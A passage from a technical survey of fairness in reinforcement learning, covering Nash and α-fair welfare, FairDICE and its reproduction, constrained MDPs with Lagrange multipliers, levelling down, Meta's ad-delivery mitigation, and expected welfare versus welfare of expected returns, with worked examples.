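To guarantee this limit, Ju and colleagues assume that every action gives every user a reward of at least ε/H. A dispatcher does not meet this condition, because refusing a request rewards no district and accepting one rewards only one district. An engineer could add a small amount to every reward, but that moves the zero point and may change which policy is best.

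The difficulty arises in practice as well as in the proof. If a neglected user's return is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the estimated product is twice the true one, while the same error for a user whose return is 5 changes the product by only 0.2%. Cousins similarly warns that the geometric mean is hard to estimate reliably from samples. Estimating Nash welfare therefore requires the most precise data about the users with the lowest returns, but a controller that seldom serves those users collects little data about them.

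For problems with too many states to list, Ju and colleagues derive a policy gradient:

Σᵢ Jᵢ(π)^(−α) ∇Jᵢ(π)

This resembles the gradient for the generalised Gini function, but each user's weight depends on their level of return instead of their rank. In practice, the program estimates both the returns and their gradients from sample runs. Ju and colleagues call the resulting estimate for Nash welfare unbiased, but a ratio of two sample averages generally isn't, and it can be very unstable when a return is close to zero. Their experiments used only randomly generated problems, so they do not show how well the method works in a realistic system. (A later section covers α-fair training for several learning agents.)

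### Learning from stored data

A hospital or transport company may not want to test a half-trained controller on its users. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead uses only records of past decisions. Overestimating an action's reward is dangerous here because the program cannot try the action and correct the estimate. Ju and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward before they optimise.

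They prove that the loss compared with the best α-fair policy is at most 2nC times the uncertainty that this best policy would encounter. The records must therefore cover the actions a fair controller would take, including in districts the old dispatcher seldom served. The proof also assumes that every user's return stays above ε even after the penalty, which is least likely in those districts.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, developed a version for neural networks. It maximises α-fair welfare minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, with a parameter β that sets the size of the penalty. Training has four parts:

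1. The program learns a weight μᵢ for each user. At the optimum under Nash welfare, this weight is 1/Jᵢ, so users with low returns get large weights.
2. A network learns to estimate the value of each state, using the weighted sum of the users' rewards.
3. For every recorded action, the program compares the reward and the value of the next state with the value of the current state. The better the action turns out, the more weight it gets.
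4. A second network learns to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to these weights.

The penalty also breaks ties, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' method. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action gives two users (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1). The Nash policy takes the first action about 58% of the time, for returns of about (1.83, 2.75). The matching user weights are 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights fixed, both actions score exactly 2, so the weighted sum alone does not determine which to take. With the penalty, the weighted sum and Nash welfare have the same unique solution.

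The first test used a small grid of four rooms, three of which contained a goal. Each goal represented one user, and the data came from 300 runs of a controller that moved at random.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random controller that produced the data | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained to maximise the total | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE with Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

FairDICE made the returns almost equal and reduced total return by about 5%. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, reproduced the balanced result with the original code, which stored the policy in a table and used an exact solver. Their earlier attempt to recreate the experiment with a neural network reached a Jain's index of at most 0.86, and only after they made the recorded behaviour less random.

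Kim and colleagues also reported strong results with simulated robots, where the "users" were goals such as speed and saving energy. These results are not evidence for the method, because an error in the code gave every recorded action the same weight, so the program only learned to imitate the data. Adema and colleagues found the error, which came from multiplying two arrays of mismatched shapes, and Kim and colleagues confirmed it.

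After the correction, many values of β produced worse policies than plain imitation. With a well-chosen β, FairDICE clearly beat imitation in one task (a running robot with expert data) and performed about equally in most others. No single rule for choosing β worked across tasks. Adema and colleagues chose it by testing policies in the simulator, but a hospital that relies on stored data could not safely test policies this way.

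Even a well-trained FairDICE policy balances only average returns. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a taxi controller on the same kind of objective, and it served only one of two passenger groups in each run. The section after next discusses this result and the harder problem of maximising Nash welfare within each run.

Adema and colleagues also tested FairDICE on unfair data. In the four rooms, 80% of the visits in the data went to one goal and 10% to each of the others. Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. Another simulation had 100 people in five groups, and groups that had received more in the past got better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when trained on random decisions, but not when trained on decisions that had favoured some groups.

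## Treating fairness as a constraint

In the running example, switching from P4 to P3 raises Nash welfare from 4.5 to 5.29, although the users go from equal returns to 7 and 4. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, object that every welfare function mixes equity with efficiency in this way, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more equal treatment. They instead require near-equality among users with equal claims, and the controller maximises the total only among policies that meet this requirement.

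### Limits and multipliers

The model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write it as maximising one expected return while others stay above set levels:

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

For fairness across users, J₀ can be the total return and cᵢ the minimum return for user i. If the designer in the running example guarantees each user 3 units, the best policy uses P2 in two runs out of three and P3 in the rest, for expected returns of (9, 3) and a total of 12.

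Training finds this policy by putting a price on each shortfall. Each limit gets a *Lagrange multiplier* λᵢ ≥ 0, and the controller maximises

L(π, λ) = J₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Jᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

While the multipliers are fixed, this is an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, so any standard algorithm can handle it. After each batch of runs, the program updates them with a small step size η:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(measured return of user i − cᵢ))

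A multiplier rises while its user is below the guaranteed level and falls, to a minimum of zero, while the user is above it. In the example, λ₁ stays at zero because user 1 always has more than 3 units. λ₂ settles around 1, which gives user 2 a weight of 2 in the total. λ₂ also measures how much the best total falls for each unit added to the guaranteed level. Raising that level from 3 to 4 lowers the best total from 12 to 11.

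An engineer could have set that weight by hand, and Paternain and colleagues note that weights and limits can produce the same efficient trade-offs. But limits work better when circumstances change. When a road closure ruled out P2 in the earlier example, a fixed weight let user 2 drop to 1 unit. With a guarantee of 3 units, the multiplier would adjust until the controller used P3 in two runs out of three and P1 in the rest, so user 2 would still average 3 units and user 1 about 8.7.

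Paternain and colleagues prove that, at the best multipliers, the highest value of L equals the best total that the limits allow. They assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy does strictly better than every limit requires. The proof uses the convexity of the set of reachable returns, and the result holds approximately for neural networks.

However, the right multiplier doesn't single out the right policy. At λ₂ = 1, P2 and P3 tie, as they do with weights set by hand, so the controller may pick either one instead of the mixture it needs. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weights ensure that it learns to do so. They prove that if the multiplier updates never stop, the controller alternates between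 policies, its long-run averages meet every limit, and the objective comes close to the best possible. This guarantee no longer holds if the engineer stops the updates and keeps the last policy. Their method therefore gives the network the multipliers as an input and keeps updating them after training.

Training can also swing back and forth because the multiplier accumulates past errors and so tends to overshoot, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how often simulated cars broke a safety limit during training with PPO. Replacing the ordinary update with a more responsive one lowered the violation rate from about 90% to 50% in one task and from 47% to 21% in another. A dispatcher that learned on real customers could break a fairness limit just as often before it settled.

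### A tolerance band around the mean

Nguyen and colleagues apply multipliers to teams of learning agents, where each agent counts as a user. Let x₁, …, x_N be what the agents receive in a run, and x̄ their mean. The designer picks a tolerance τ, and any outcome within τx̄ of the mean is equal enough. An agent's *excess* is its distance outside this band, in either direction:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

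The *Minimum Reallocation of Excess* (MRE) compares these excesses with their own mean ē:

H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|

For example, with τ = 0.2 and outcomes of (4, 9, 11, 16), the band runs from 8 to 12. The excesses are (4, 0, 0, 4), and H is 4. Moving 4 units from the last agent to the first would bring every agent into the band. Nguyen and colleagues interpret H as the smallest amount of benefit that must be transferred between agents to restore near-equality.

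Training keeps the expected value of H/N at or below a limit ε. Every few runs, the program updates a single multiplier λ using λ ← max(0, λ + η(H/N − ε)). It subtracts λ times an inequality term from each action's advantage. This method works with most existing algorithms. In some versions, each agent outside the band also gets a penalty proportional to its own excess.

The interpretation fails in simple cases. With a tolerance of zero, every departure from equality should count. But if two users receive 0 and 10, each is 5 units from the mean, so their excesses are equal and H is zero, as it is for (5, 5). The same holds for any two users, whatever the tolerance, because they are always equally far from their mean. P1 and P4 therefore get the same perfect score, as does (0, 0, 10, 10), where all four users are 5 units from the mean.

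A fairer outcome can even get a worse score. Moving one unit from the third agent to the first changes (0, 0, 10, 10) to (1, 0, 9, 10). The distances from the mean become 4, 5, 4 and 5, and H rises from 0 to 1. This is a counterexample to Nguyen and colleagues' proposition that a Pigou-Dalton transfer never raises H. Their argument holds for transfers of excess, but moving benefit between agents changes the excesses in other ways.

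H measures how evenly the deviations are spread, regardless of their size. A controller could give everything to the same half of the agents in every run and still meet the limit. The multiplier λ would then stay at zero, and so would the penalties on individual agents, because λ multiplies them too. The constraint therefore cannot guarantee equity for each identified agent, contrary to the paper's central claim. Like the Gini index, H also stays the same when two agents' outcomes are swapped, so it doesn't depend on their identities.

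This is easy to fix. With zero tolerance, the amount of benefit that must be transferred between users is half the sum of |xᵢ − x̄|, which is 5 for (0, 10) and 10 for (0, 0, 10, 10). With a tolerance band, it is the larger of the total benefit above the band and the total shortfall below it. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, already used a measure without a band at Meta, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of an advertisement's views and a target share.

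### Results in two games

MRE does detect the case in which one agent takes everything, and both test games encourage that outcome. In *Matthew Effect*, ten agents chase three moving targets, and every catch makes an agent larger and faster. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method lowered MRE and raised the worst-off agent's result, with a similar or higher total. In *Job Scheduling*, four agents share one server, so equal shares would be 0.25 each if the server were always in use. The table gives averages over 100 runs. COMA and WQMIX are general methods for training teams, while FEN and SOTO were built for fairness.

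| Method | Server use | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Coefficient of variation | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 17.58 |
| COMA with limit | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.46 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with limit | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 9.08 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 10.90 |
| FEN with limit | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 7.43 |
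| SOTO, generalised Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 | 22.87 |
| SOTO, α-fair | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 21.19 |
| SOTO with limit | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 17.90 |

For COMA, FEN and SOTO, the coefficient of variation fell along with MRE, so the gains in equality are real. But even in the most equal of these results, FEN with the limit, one agent has about ten times as much as another.

With WQMIX, adding the limit on inequality raised MRE from 0.05 to 9.08 and halved the lowest agent's share. Nguyen and colleagues point out that server use more than doubled, which may be a good trade-off. The result is still odd, because their method is supposed to reduce to ordinary training when the limit is met, and ordinary WQMIX was already close to equal.

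In the SOTO results, one agent took nearly all the server time under a generalised Gini objective. An equal split of the same server time would have scored far higher on that objective, so the training failed to maximise it. The result therefore doesn't support the complaint about welfare functions.

### Limits on workload

The same method can distribute burdens. In *AdaFair-MARL*, Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025) simulated three hospital workers who resuscitate a patient by fetching equipment, compressing the chest and giving rescue breaths. The constraint requires Jain's index, calculated from the number of steps each worker completes, to reach a threshold. A multiplier, capped at 20, rises while the index is too low. They compared this approach with QMIX, a standard team-learning method, using either no penalty or a fixed one.

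| Method | Task success | Jain's index | Episodes that met the limit | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.83 | 0.33 | – | 0 |
| QMIX, fixed penalty | 0.87 | 0.43 | – | 10 |
| QMIX, fixed penalty | 0.90 | 0.47 | – | 30 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Threshold 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 99% | 7.4 |
| Threshold 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 99% | 20.0 |

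Workloads were more balanced with the adaptive multiplier, and task success hardly fell. But the claim of near-perfect compliance doesn't fit the other figures. The average index is 0.67, but it would be at least 0.74 if 99% of episodes had reached 0.75. The row for 0.65 has the same problem. At the strictest threshold, the multiplier stayed at its cap of 20 in every run, although it should fall once the workers meet the limit. It therefore acted as a fixed penalty, but fixed penalties of 10 and 30 achieved much less balance, so the penalty's size alone does not explain the improvement.

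### Parity between groups over time

Other researchers limit the gap between demographic groups. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a job-training programme to explain why equal decisions are not enough. The programme may admit two groups at the same rate, but members of one may drop out more often because of problems with transport or caregiving. Decisions also change people's later prospects. For example, a loan raises the borrower's credit score if they repay it and lowers it if they default.

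Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, trained a simulated lender with the constraint that, among applicants who would repay, approval rates in the two groups could differ by at most 0.05 at every step. But a lender never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid. If it checks only the applicants it approved, the approval rate is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero. Three existing fairness methods that relied on approved applicants left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about the same as ordinary PPO.

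Their own method predicts what rejected applicants would have done. It penalises the estimated gap once the gap exceeds half the limit, leaving the other half as a margin for prediction errors. It also discourages the lender from rejecting people unlike anyone it has approved before, since predictions about them are unreliable. The gap fell from 0.38 to 0.03, and the lender's reward fell by 23%, from 1,625 to 1,246.

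In a simulation of school admissions where the aim was equal exam pass rates, no method met the limit, and the smallest gap was 0.12. The students' starting qualifications had more effect than anything the controller could do, and a multiplier cannot enforce a limit that no available policy meets.

### Levelling down

A controller can close a gap between users by making the better-off ones worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that much work on fairness in machine learning permits levelling down by default, because it measures fairness only by equality.

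A constrained controller still maximises the total within the limit. It would choose 100 each over 0.01 each, which answers the earlier complaint that an inequality index rates the two equally. But the limit can exclude a policy that is better for every user. Suppose the only policies give two users returns of (10, 4) and (3, 3), and the limit allows no gap. The controller has to choose (3, 3), which is worse for both users.

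The multiplier shows how this happens. If user 1 is ahead and the limit is J₁ − J₂ ≤ ε, the controller maximises

(1 − λ)J₁ + (1 + λ)J₂ + λε

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), which limits the reward gap between two groups, describes the effect as giving more weight to the group with the lower reward and less to the other. Once λ passes 1, user 1's weight is negative, so the controller's objective increases when user 1's reward falls, even if user 2 gains nothing.

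Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved a related result for classifiers that give each person a favourable or unfavourable decision. Tightening a parity limit can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions, even though the classifier remains optimal within the limit. This can happen because the classifier is optimised for accuracy, not for the groups' total benefit.

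An egalitarian may answer that levelling down is better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. This is reasonable for somebody who weighs equality against other values. But a hard limit gives equality absolute priority, so a designer who imposes one can't use this defence.

Meta's advertising system is an example from outside the laboratory. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta had to bring the audience that sees a housing advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it, by gender and estimated race. Timmaraju and colleagues describe Meta's controller for doing this, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust bids for advertising space. Its reward rises with views by under-served groups and falls with views by over-served groups.

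*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's mitigation system applied to one advertisement in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested for a racial gap, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But advertisements using the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. In four of six pairs for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The two advertisements in a pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

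In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in a harvesting game where one group of agents moves more slowly. They used a fixed penalty on gaps between the groups instead of a limit. The gaps shrank, but slow and fast agents lost similar proportions of their reward, so the slow agents ended up with less than they had without the penalty.

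Imana and colleagues recommend also requiring that the total number of views not fall. In the advertising simulations of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a parity limit alone reduced men's benefit and left women's unchanged, and holding the total fixed prevented this. This requirement is too strict when helping one user takes more from another than it gives. In the running example, only P1 reaches the maximum total of 13, so user 2 would be left with 1 unit. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead forbids any loss to the best-performing agents, which would also rule out every move away from P1.

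### Minimum guarantees or limits on gaps

A guaranteed minimum avoids levelling down without an extra rule. If a policy gives every user at least the minimum, any policy that dominates it does too, and has a higher total. The controller therefore always ends up with an undominated policy. With a minimum of 3, for example, it would choose (10, 4) over (3, 3). Its multipliers can only add to a user's weight, so no weight becomes negative.

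Raising the minimum moves the controller from the utilitarian objective towards maximin. In the running example, a minimum of 1 selects P1, 4 selects P3, and 4.5 selects P4. At 5, no policy meets the minimum, and the multiplier for user 2 grows without bound. Designers therefore need to know roughly what is achievable, and a minimum that works on a quiet day may be impossible to meet when demand doubles. Limits on the gaps between users rarely have this problem in a system that can refuse service, because serving nobody satisfies them.

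The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on how the agents are trained. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, which rises when that agent is below the minimum. But it averages the multipliers when the team chooses its actions, so the average barely changes if one agent in a hundred falls short.

Once every user has the minimum, only the total counts. With a minimum of 3, a controller would choose (101, 3) over (51, 51) because the total is two units higher. A limit on the gap would rule that out, and it is the more natural choice where people's relative position matters, as with colleagues who share a shift. It is also safer there. If the three hospital workers have a fixed list of tasks, levelling down is impossible because one can do less only if another does more. When two users share a fixed total,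 the two kinds of limit are equivalent. With 12 units to divide, guaranteeing each user at least 5 is the same as allowing a gap of at most 2.

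## Fair on average, in each run or at each moment

When the designers in the running example guarantee each user 3 units, the best policy uses P2 in two runs out of three and P3 in the rest. User 2 then gets 3 units on average, but only 2.5 in most runs, so the controller keeps the guarantee only if it applies to the average rather than to every run. Welfare functions require the same choice. A designer can average each user's return over many runs and score the averages, or score each run and average the scores.

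### Two scores for the same policy

Let G be the vector of the users' returns in one run, let W be a welfare function, and let E stand for the average over all possible runs. The *welfare of expected returns* is W(E[G]), and the *expected welfare* is E[W(G)]. If W is the total, the two are equal. If W is concave, as the minimum, the generalised Gini function and the geometric mean all are, Jensen's inequality applies:

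E[W(G)] ≤ W(E[G])

Fan and colleagues show how far apart the two sides can be. One policy tosses a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other always gives both users slightly less than a half, say 0.49. With the geometric mean as W, the scores are:

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

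The difference is smaller in the running example, but it still changes the choice. Suppose each policy gives its listed returns in every run. If a designer uses P2 in one run out of six and P3 in the rest, the Nash welfare of the expected returns is 5.30, compared with 5.29 for P3 alone. But the mixture's expected Nash welfare is 5.24, so a designer who scores each run should use P3 every time. Choosing randomly between policies can never raise expected welfare above that of the best policy in the mixture, because the mixture's expected welfare is an average of theirs.

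Siddique and colleagues, Mandal and Gan, and Ju and colleagues all maximise the welfare of expected returns. This objective permits behaviour like that of the taxi controller in *AETDICE*, which served only one of two passenger groups in each run. If the favoured group varies from run to run, the groups' average returns can be balanced even though one group gets no taxi in each run.

### The case for equal chances

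Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that Harsanyi's theorem gives no value to a "fair shake". Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two people, A and B, have equal claims to it. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin. If giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is no better than choosing A. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, make the same point with one kidney and two patients who need it equally.

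Bradley and Stefánsson add that a theory is incompatible with Diamond's view if it values each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the values, as expected welfare does. Suppose the controller in the running example could also reach (1, 12), the mirror image of P1. Using P1 in every run has an expected Nash welfare of 3.46, and so does tossing a coin between P1 and its mirror image. But the coin toss raises the welfare of expected returns from 3.46 to 6.5. If every policy leaves somebody badly off, varying who that is does not raise expected welfare, so a controller that maximises it may put the same district last every day.

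One of Harsanyi's two replies was that, under Diamond's reasoning, the government would never hand over the good. Once A wins the toss, the government must again choose between giving A the good and tossing a coin, so it should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that B has already had an equal chance, and a government that remembers the first toss has no reason for a second.

Epstein and Segal illustrate the need for memory with two people, A and B, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, a first unit of money adds 2 and a second adds 1. The government wants to maximise the product of the two utilities. Its best plan in advance is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, for expected utilities of 7 each. But if A wins the toss and the government recalculates from scratch, it gives all the money to B, because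 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it always does this, each person's expected utility falls to 6.5. Epstein and Segal therefore want the government to keep to the plan. Somebody who cares about expected welfare would say that B should get the money because B has no health, even though both people would have preferred the original plan before the toss.

Harsanyi's other reply was to ask why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". By that reasoning, residents of a sparse district could just as easily have been born elsewhere, so they have already had their chance, even if a dispatcher never serves them. Epstein and Segal leave open when a society should start counting chances. For a dispatcher, the natural starting point is when the company switches it on. By then the addresses are fixed, and a policy that always favours the dense district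 gives residents elsewhere no chance.

### The case for judging outcomes

The opposing view is that people have to live with what they actually get. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) imagines a change in the climate that will either benefit high latitudes and harm low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the world ends up far more unequal and worse overall than it would have been, but nobody's expected well-being falls, because everyone has a chance of gaining. A planner who looks only at expected well-being has to call the change harmless, despite knowing for certain that the result will be bad.

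Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) turn this into an argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger treats both with one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825. A guardian who knew only the odds would choose the second medicine for either child.

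But suppose the stranger would choose the first medicine if she knew who was going to lose, whether it was Adam or Bill, because she thinks the loser's sight matters more than the winner's extra gain. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it is irrational for her to choose differently just because she does not know the loser's name. If she accepts their argument, she rejects an option with higher expected utility for both children.

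They apply the reasoning to a 2009 decision by a US task force, which advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Screening would still have helped some of the women who ended up worst off, those with undiagnosed cancer.

The choice between the medicines also depends on the welfare function. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the generalised Gini function scores the second medicine at 0.79 once the loser is known, below the first medicine's 0.8. Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean, scores the second medicine at 0.806, so even a stranger who judged outcomes this way would choose it.

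Their argument does not apply to Diamond's example, where the choice determines who loses and no equal division is available. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a fair lottery may be valuable in such a case. Someone can consistently prefer 0.49 each to a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and prefer the coin toss to always giving the 1 to the same person. Neither score matches both preferences, because the welfare of expected returns ranks the coin toss above 0.49 each, and expected Nash welfare rates the coin toss and always giving the 1 to the same person as equally bad.

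Some economists have proposed a weighted sum of the two scores, but Fleurbaey objects that this combines the drawbacks of both. Another remedy is to count the value of having had a fair chance as part of each outcome. A controller would then give users some credit for runs in which they could have done well but did not, and someone would have to decide how much a lost chance is worth to a person who got no delivery.

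The choice of formula also matters to a designer who chooses expected welfare. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank policies identically when applied to expected returns, but can rank them differently when applied to each run and then averaged. Suppose one policy gives two users (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability, and another always gives (4, 4). The expected geometric mean is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, but the expected sum of logarithms is higher for the second. Both users always receive the same return as each other under either policy, so inequality cannot be the reason for preferring the second, and each user does better on average under the first.

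Fleurbaey considers this extra caution hard to justify. He recommends scoring each outcome by its *equally distributed equivalent*, the amount that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. The geometric mean is such a measure, and so is the generalised Gini function when its weights add up to 1, but the sum of logarithms is not.

### When repeated runs remove the conflict

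Suppose a controller tosses a coin every day to choose between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for the same two users. After one day, the geometric mean of their returns is 0. Over longer periods, the expected geometric mean of their average daily returns is 2.5 for two days, about 4.7 for ten days and 4.97 for a hundred. It approaches 5, the welfare of expected returns, because good and bad days even out. A controller that alternated between the two users would reach 5 after two days, but it would have to keep track of whose turn it was.

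The two scores therefore nearly agree over many runs if the users stay the same, their luck changes from run to run, and a good day makes up for a bad one. Parcel delivery to regular customers may meet all three conditions. Kidney allocation does not, since a patient who dies after losing the first lottery cannot benefit from the second. A taxi service also fails to meet them for passengers who use it only once.

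An average used to judge fairness should cover only what varies while the system is in use. In the wireless simulation by Iradukunda and colleagues, the user who did badly changed from one training run to the next, so the users would have looked equal on average over many runs. But an operator installs one trained network, and its users would keep their good or bad luck until someone retrained it.

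If each policy eventually settles into the same recurring pattern in every run, each user's long-run average is also the same in every run, so scoring before or after averaging across runs makes no difference. The conflict is greatest in short runs and in runs where discounting gives the first few steps most of the weight.

### Why scoring each run is harder

With finitely many states and actions, a computer can efficiently find the policy that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that expected Nash welfare is much harder to maximise, even when nothing happens by chance. They start from the known problem of dividing indivisible items among people so that the product of their benefits is as large as possible. Each item becomes a state, and the controller passes through the states in order. In each state it chooses who gets the item, and that person's reward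 is the item's value to them. A policy that maximises expected Nash welfare in this system would also solve the division problem.

The division problem is *APX-hard*, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the optimum. The same limit applies to the controller. The difficulty disappears under the welfare of expected returns because allocating items at random makes them divisible. A 30% chance of an item worth 10 counts as 3 units, so the controller can balance expected returns exactly without searching through combinations of whole items. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and small problems may still be easy.

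Scoring each run also means the controller may need a memory, whereas under the welfare of expected returns a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. Fan and colleagues mention an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair this week, it needs a record of who got their favourite last week.

Their formal example has n users. One user, chosen at random, first gets a reward of 1. Later, the controller must choose one user to leave out while all the others get 1. If it leaves out the lucky user, everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends with 0 and so the geometric mean is 0. The state at the time of the choice doesn't show who was lucky, so a controller without memory can only guess, and its expected welfare is 1/n. With ten users, remembering who was lucky raises expected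 welfare from 0.1 to 1. If welfare is instead computed from expected returns, a controller that guesses at random already has a perfect score, because each user gets 1 on average.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-learning, keeps a table with a vector Q(s, a) of estimated future returns for every state and action. At the start of each run, it sets the vector of accumulated returns, r_acc, to zero. At step c, counting from zero, it does the following:

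1. It usually takes the action for which W(r_acc + γᶜQ(s, a)) is highest, and occasionally a random action in order to explore.
2. It observes the reward vector r and the next state s′, and finds the action a* for which W(γQ(s′, a*)) is highest.
3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
4. It adds γᶜr to r_acc.

When choosing an action, Welfare Q-learning counts what users have already received, unlike GGF-DQN. In the earlier two-step example, where user 1 starts with 4 units, it would correctly choose Up at the second step.

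However, the learning rule in step 2 still leaves out past returns, which can lead the controller to choose badly earlier in the run. Suppose the controller can also end the run at the first step, for (3, 3). If it continues, it gets (4, 0) and then chooses between Up, worth (0, 3), and Down, worth (1.5, 1.5). Ignoring discounting, it should continue and choose Up, for (4, 3). But the geometric mean of (0, 3) is zero, so the table is updated as if the controller will choose Down. The estimate for continuing is therefore (5.5, 1.5), with a geometric mean of 2.87. Stopping has a geometric mean of 3, so the controller stops. User 1 gets one unit less than if the controller had continued and chosen Up, and user 2 gets the same, even though the controller's choice and the assumption behind it come from the same table.

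The method also does not fully maximise expected welfare. Q contains average future returns, so the controller scores what users have received plus what they can expect. If an action leads with equal chance to (1, 0) or (0, 1), the table records (0.5, 0.5), and the controller chooses this action over a certain (0.49, 0.49). Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid this same gamble, though here the randomness comes from the environment.

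Their proof that the table always converges also has a gap, because it relies on the claim that one round of updating brings two slightly different tables closer together. Suppose one table has (1, 9.01) and (9, 1) for the two actions in a state, and another has (1, 9) and (9.01, 1). The tables differ by 0.01, but under Nash welfare the first passes (1, 9.01) back to earlier states and the second passes back (9.01, 1). One update drives them about 8 units apart, before discounting. The method may still converge in many problems, but a near-tie between actions that favour different users can make the estimates jump.

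Fan and colleagues tested it in two grid worlds, with runs of 10,000 steps and results averaged over 50 repetitions. In the first, a taxi carried one passenger at a time on several routes, and each route counted as a user. They compared Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives:

| Method | Result in the taxi problem |
|---|---|
| Welfare Q-learning | Highest Nash welfare, second-highest total |
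| The same table, but ignoring past returns when acting | Lower Nash welfare and lower total |
| Best fixed weights found by a search | Lowest Nash welfare, highest total |
| Switching between the best policies for each route | Nash welfare slightly below Welfare Q-learning |

No set of fixed weights made the taxi serve every route. The switching method worked well because a good taxi policy concentrates on one route for a while before moving to another. The method needed a separate search to find the best switching interval, 227 steps.

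In the second problem, a controller gathered gold, gems and swords, which appeared in random places and could vanish. Switching did worse here, since a controller looking for gold walked past nearby gems. The controller with fixed weights neglected the swords. After the researchers raised the reward for swords, it gathered them but neglected the gems, while the controller trained on Nash welfare kept roughly the same balance.

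Such long runs favour the method. After a taxi has made hundreds of trips, most of what each user will receive is already settled, so errors in predicting the rest matter less. Kidney allocation, where one decision may determine the outcome, would be a harder test. The experiments also used tables instead of neural networks, and learning slowed as the number of users grew.

### Choosing when to check

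Even if every run ends fairly, some users may have waited much longer than others. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give the example of dividing 80,000 vaccines between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then does the same for country B. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends with 40,000 under either plan, but the first leaves people in country B unprotected for longer.

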